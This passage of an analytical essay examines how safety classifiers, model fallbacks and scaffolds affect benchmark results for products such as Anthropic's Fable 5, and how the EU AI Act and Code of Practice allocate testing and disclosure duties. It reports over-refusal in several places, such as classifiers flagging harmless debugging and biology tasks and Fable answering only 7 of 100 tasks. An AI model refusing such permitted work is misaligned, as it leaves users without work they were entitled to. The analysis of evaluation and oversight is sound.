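Fable 5 was available for only a few days before Anthropic suspended access on June 12. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* attributes the suspension to a US export-control directive. Fable 5 returned under the same name with a new cybersecurity classifier.

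Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares results from before and after the model's return. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in tasks that involve finding faults using a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a benchmark of professional-services work, the score hardly changed, going from 43.6% to 43.3%.

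Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier flagging harmless debugging requests more often, which is plausible given where the loss occurred. But it also says that the re-release "seems to struggle with diagnosis", which suggests that the model itself is weaker. If the classifier caused the drop, Opus was doing more of the diagnosis, and Fable may have been as good at it as before. Mercor doesn't report the number of fallbacks in each test, which would help to settle this.

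Anthropic also updated the biology classifier in August to reduce false alarms, but refusals remained very common in specialist tests. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, collected 10,552 runs with Fable 5.1. On one benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio was reluctant to compare Fable's scores with Opus 5's because the tasks the two models attempted differed in number and difficulty. Refusals also depended on the scaffold. On another benchmark, Fable refused 49.3% of the time in one scaffold and 16.8% in a second, while Opus 5 mostly showed the opposite pattern.

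Some Opus models now switch too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity requests, and that Opus 5.5 can also fall back to Opus 5 on biology and frontier model development. When Fable is compared with one of these Opus models, both sets of results may therefore include answers from a fallback model.

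Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps the same design. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Most published benchmark scores were measured with safeguards on, but the cybersecurity and protein design scores are for Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer restrictions. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. Fable 5.2 customers shouldn't expect that result, since many such requests will go to Opus.

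On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The small difference suggests that the safeguards had little effect on this test, though Anthropic doesn't report how many fallbacks occurred.

OpenAI has also put several models behind one product name, mainly for a different reason. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based partly on how difficult the request seemed. Developers who used the API chose the model themselves, so their tests did not cover the router's decisions. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moved some emotionally sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen, which is closer to what Anthropic does. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked, whereas Anthropic's apps show a notice and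 label the answer.

The router could also fail by itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it broke for part of GPT-5's launch day and made the product seem much less capable. Anyone who tested ChatGPT during those hours would have recorded a low score for GPT-5.

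## What developers disclose and what European law asks them to test

Testers could separate Fable's answers from Opus's because Anthropic recorded the switches, and they learned of the hidden safeguard because Anthropic had described it in a document. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to run and report some tests, but it leaves a large gap for products that one company builds on another company's model, such as the online shop's refund assistant.

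### Models and systems in the AI Act

The Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. An AI system works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. This is close to the distinction between a base model and a deployed pipeline. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system because it has some kind of interface, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. Both sets of rules can therefore apply to one product.

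The Act puts most duties on the "provider", roughly the company that puts a model or system on the market under its own name or builds a system for its own use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, delayed the rules for high-risk systems by more than a year. The main duties and dates are now:

| Provider of | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 |
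| A model with "systemic risk" | Also evaluate the model and reduce those risks | 2 August 2025 |
| A system that talks to people | Make clear that it is an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| A high-risk system in a listed area, such as hiring or credit | Test the whole system and show that it meets the Act's requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| A high-risk system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The same | 2 August 2028 |

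Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, based partly on how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use.

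### What the Code says about scaffolds and tools

The Act gives little detail about how to evaluate a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds more in a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere among the signatories. A company can cite the Code to show how it complies, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

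The safety chapter covers models, not systems, but it recognises that surrounding software and available computing power can change a model's effects. Its rules on elicitation therefore set two minimum standards. Evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. They must also match the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use includes any products the provider is planning or considering. It also includes existing products built on similar models, if the provider knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

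The first standard tests capability, and the second comes closer to testing product behaviour. Both apply only to systemic risks. The Code names four that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider could therefore test its model in a customer-service scaffold with a payment tool and meet the standard without checking whether the model handles refunds correctly.

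Signatories report the results to the Commission's AI Office, including how they elicited the model, how they scored it and how the scores differ between settings. They must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited, much as Anthropic compared Fable with Mythos on Terminal-Bench. They must also give evaluators enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower a capability score, such as Fable's refusals in the API and the errors that ended some of Starace's runs.

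The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to reveal most faults. A fault that affects 5% of runs has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of appearing in none of them.

### Who has to test the refund assistant?

Suppose the shop licenses its model from another company and adds the policy search, the critic and the payment tool itself. None of these additions changes the model, so the shop doesn't take on the model provider's duties. Even a company that fine-tunes a model doesn't automatically take on those duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the shop is the provider of the refund system.

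The model's provider has to give the shop information about the model's abilities and limits. If the model has systemic risk, the provider also has to evaluate it for that risk. Under the Code, the provider would do this using scaffolds similar to those it expects customers to build. The provider may know that many customers build refund assistants, but it probably doesn't know about this shop's critic or outdated policy files.

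The shop has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, and it must not use prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation. Refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act doesn't require the shop to test whether the assistant refunds the right amount, whether the critic improves its decisions or whether the payment went through. Systems outside the high-risk and transparency categories face no requirements, and the European Commission says that an estimate made when it proposed the Act put their share at 85%.

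So neither company has a clear duty under the Act to test the combination. Contract, consumer and data-protection law still apply, and customers will soon complain if a shop keeps promising refunds it doesn't pay. The shop therefore has a good reason to test, but it doesn't have to show anyone the results.

The shop's obligations change if it uses the same pipeline to decide who may pay in instalments. Judging a person's creditworthiness is a listed high-risk use, so from December 2027 the shop would have to test the complete system before using it, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It couldn't avoid this by treating the search, the critic and the loan tool as separate products. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The draft applies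 the same principle to agents. The use would still be high-risk if an employee approved each decision.

The shop would need the model company's help, and the 2026 regulation strengthens the shop's position. The two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the shop needs to comply. The same rule applies to suppliers of other components, unless they publish them under a free and open-source licence. That exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. Breaking the rule can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the regulation doesn't list what the access must include, so the shop would have to negotiate for something like a record of every fallback.

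If the shop instead buys a finished assistant and then uses it for credit decisions, the seller must share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give the shop access for testing. The seller is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. Companies that use a general assistant such as ChatGPT for a high-risk purpose may also take on a provider's duties, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

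### Gaps that remain

Some of the gaps concern serious risks. For example, a small company could build a very effective hacking agent by adding a good scaffold and specialist tools to a leading model. The model's provider has to consider such uses if they are reasonably foreseeable, but it can't test a scaffold it doesn't know about. The small company has no systemic-risk duties because it doesn't provide the model, and its product may not fall under any high-risk category.

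Updates create another gap. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. If the shop launches the instalment assistant in November 2027 and rewrites the critic's prompt the following spring, it could argue that the new prompt is not a significant design change. Yet Vaid's experiments showed how much a single sentence in a prompt can matter.

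The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as Claude Code or ChatGPT. The shop's assistant would have two supervisors, the AI Office for the model and a national authority for the system. Both authorities could miss a fault that arises only when the model and system are combined, although the regulation requires them to cooperate.

A single supervisor wouldn't have prevented Claude Code's problems in spring 2026. Under the Code of Practice, a company that deploys its own model must also monitor it inside its products, but only for systemic risk. A coding assistant's failure to retain information is not a systemic risk, and ordinary coding help is not listed as a high-risk use.

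### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Where the law doesn't require disclosure, readers depend on what developers and researchers choose to publish. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tried to measure this disclosure in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They began after finding two reports with SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what was nominally the same model. The scores came from different scaffolds, and after an afternoon's reading Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which one to cite.

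Eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question-and-answer or coding tests each received 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields. A paper's overall score was the average across those fields. The scores measure how much a paper discloses, not whether its results are right.

| Field | What a reader needs to know | Agent papers | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Benchmark version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
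| Harness | Scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule and software environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference | Model, settings, number of attempts and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper received full marks for the harness, mainly because of a strict but sensible requirement for a fingerprint of the exact software environment. Several papers instead named an environment by a label, which its owner can later attach to different software.

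Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that the harness field, which applies only to agents, pulls the agent average down. It actually raises it slightly. Without that field, the average would be

(0.56 + 0.56 + 0.00 + 0.31) / 4 = 0.36.

The largest difference is in the scores for reporting cost, which look inconsistent. MBPP, one of the older tests, received full marks for reporting the computing and carbon emissions of *training*. SWE-bench also reported training time but received zero because it didn't give the cost of running the test. If MBPP had also received zero, the average for the older tests would fall from 0.66 to 0.59.

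One person did all the scoring in a single pass, which risks this kind of inconsistency. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think another scorer might reasonably change two or three of the scores. Moving one score by half a point changes the agent average by about 0.01 and the other average by about 0.03, so a few such changes wouldn't close the gap. The choice of papers matters more, because twelve well-known papers are not a representative sample and some are several years old. SWE-bench scored 0.20 partly because its original paper came out before most of the scaffolds that people now use with it.

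The audit found omissions but no false statements. This is a reason for software to record the details automatically, since a reviewer can't easily recover details that nobody wrote down.

### What developers publish about their agents

Benchmark papers contain little information about commercial products. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 deployed agents. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

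These figures show how rarely a buyer can check whether an agent was tested. We can't tell from them how many agents went untested, because developers may have run tests they didn't publish. Many of these agents run on a model that has its own safety report, but Gringras's results and the studies of retrieval show why that report can't replace a test of the agent.

Developers of leading models report some of their test conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the Code's rules on elicitation. The reported details include flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in some weapons-related tests, scores that allowed five attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

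### Formats for reporting a run

Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a short file that the scaffold saves after every run, with an entry for each of their five fields. The system prompt can appear as a hash, a short code computed from the text. Two runs with the same hash almost certainly used the same prompt, so readers can check whether the prompts match without seeing them. A changed hash would have alerted Claude Code's testers to the unannounced length limit in April 2026.

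The file would be less useful for Fable 5 because it has one entry for the model's name and none for a fallback model, a critic or the documents that a search returned. If Opus wrote the answer, every entry could be filled in correctly and the answer could still appear to come from Fable. Recording which model wrote each response would fix this.

*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a framework that separates the model, the scaffold and the "world", to help readers distinguish the model's contribution from support such as proof-checking software and outside information. Its template describes all three in terms of identity, policy, budget and trace. The paper applies the template to public reports of AI systems solving open mathematical problems and finds that the reports leave out information readers need to make that distinction.

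This framework covers more of a pipeline than a list of settings does, because it includes the agent's surroundings in the explanation. But measuring how much each part contributed still requires an ablation, even with a full description.

OpenAI starts from the claim the evaluator wants to support. For a claim about the best a system can do, it recommends the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably choose. The evaluator then reports the tools, budget and cost, and explains why the setup is credible. This prevents the common mistake of describing a test in detail and then using the score for a purpose it doesn't suit. But it takes more judgement than filling in a form, and two evaluators could disagree about what counts as credible.

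All of these formats depend on a shared vocabulary, which the field doesn't yet have. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how researchers use "harness" and "scaffold" in different senses. If an entry lists only "standard harness", readers could disagree about whether it means the prompt and tools or the whole test program.

### Would private access for auditors be enough?

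Developers have reasonable objections to publishing everything. A system prompt or critic may have taken months to develop, and a competitor could copy it in minutes. Publishing the exact rules of a safety filter would help people get around it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its hidden safeguard before reversing the policy. Full transcripts can contain customers' personal data, and they can reveal test questions that search agents may then find online.

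Letting auditors see this material in confidence deals with much of the problem. The Code requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. The evaluators agree to protect trade secrets in return for access to the system prompt and, where appropriate, the model's internal activity, its reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

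It also bars signatories from storing or analysing the test inputs and outputs without permission, which protects the evaluators' questions. With a rule like this, ARC Prize might have agreed to test Fable 5 on its private questions.

Some evaluators who test a model after its release have further protections. The developer can't retaliate against them for findings made in good faith, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms make a private audit more credible, but the developer still sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

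For a pipeline, the main weakness is that the Code gives outside evaluators this access to the model but doesn't explicitly extend it to a finished product's retrieved documents, critic messages or tool logs. An auditor could examine a model's activations and still not know whether the shop's critic had the current policy. The AI Office has broader powers over products whose maker also developed the model. It can order the company to give access to the system, explain it and keep relevant data, and it can appoint independent experts. But these powers are for enforcing the Act, which sets no standard for how well an ordinary coding assistant or refund tool must work.

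A confidential audit also doesn't help a buyer who can't read it. Some of the most useful facts are safe to publish, such as the scaffold's version, the date, the budget, whether a critic was active and how many answers came from another model. Vals AI's counts of fallbacks showed that Fable 5.1's SRE Bench score was a poor measure of Fable alone, without revealing anything about how Anthropic's classifiers worked. Auditors could confirm that the published facts are accurate while keeping the prompts and transcripts confidential.

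That confirmation would need regular renewal. Anthropic updates Claude Code so often that a product audit lasting 20 business days could easily end with a report on a version that few people still use. The auditor would need either continuing access or prompt notice of changes, including those without a new version number.
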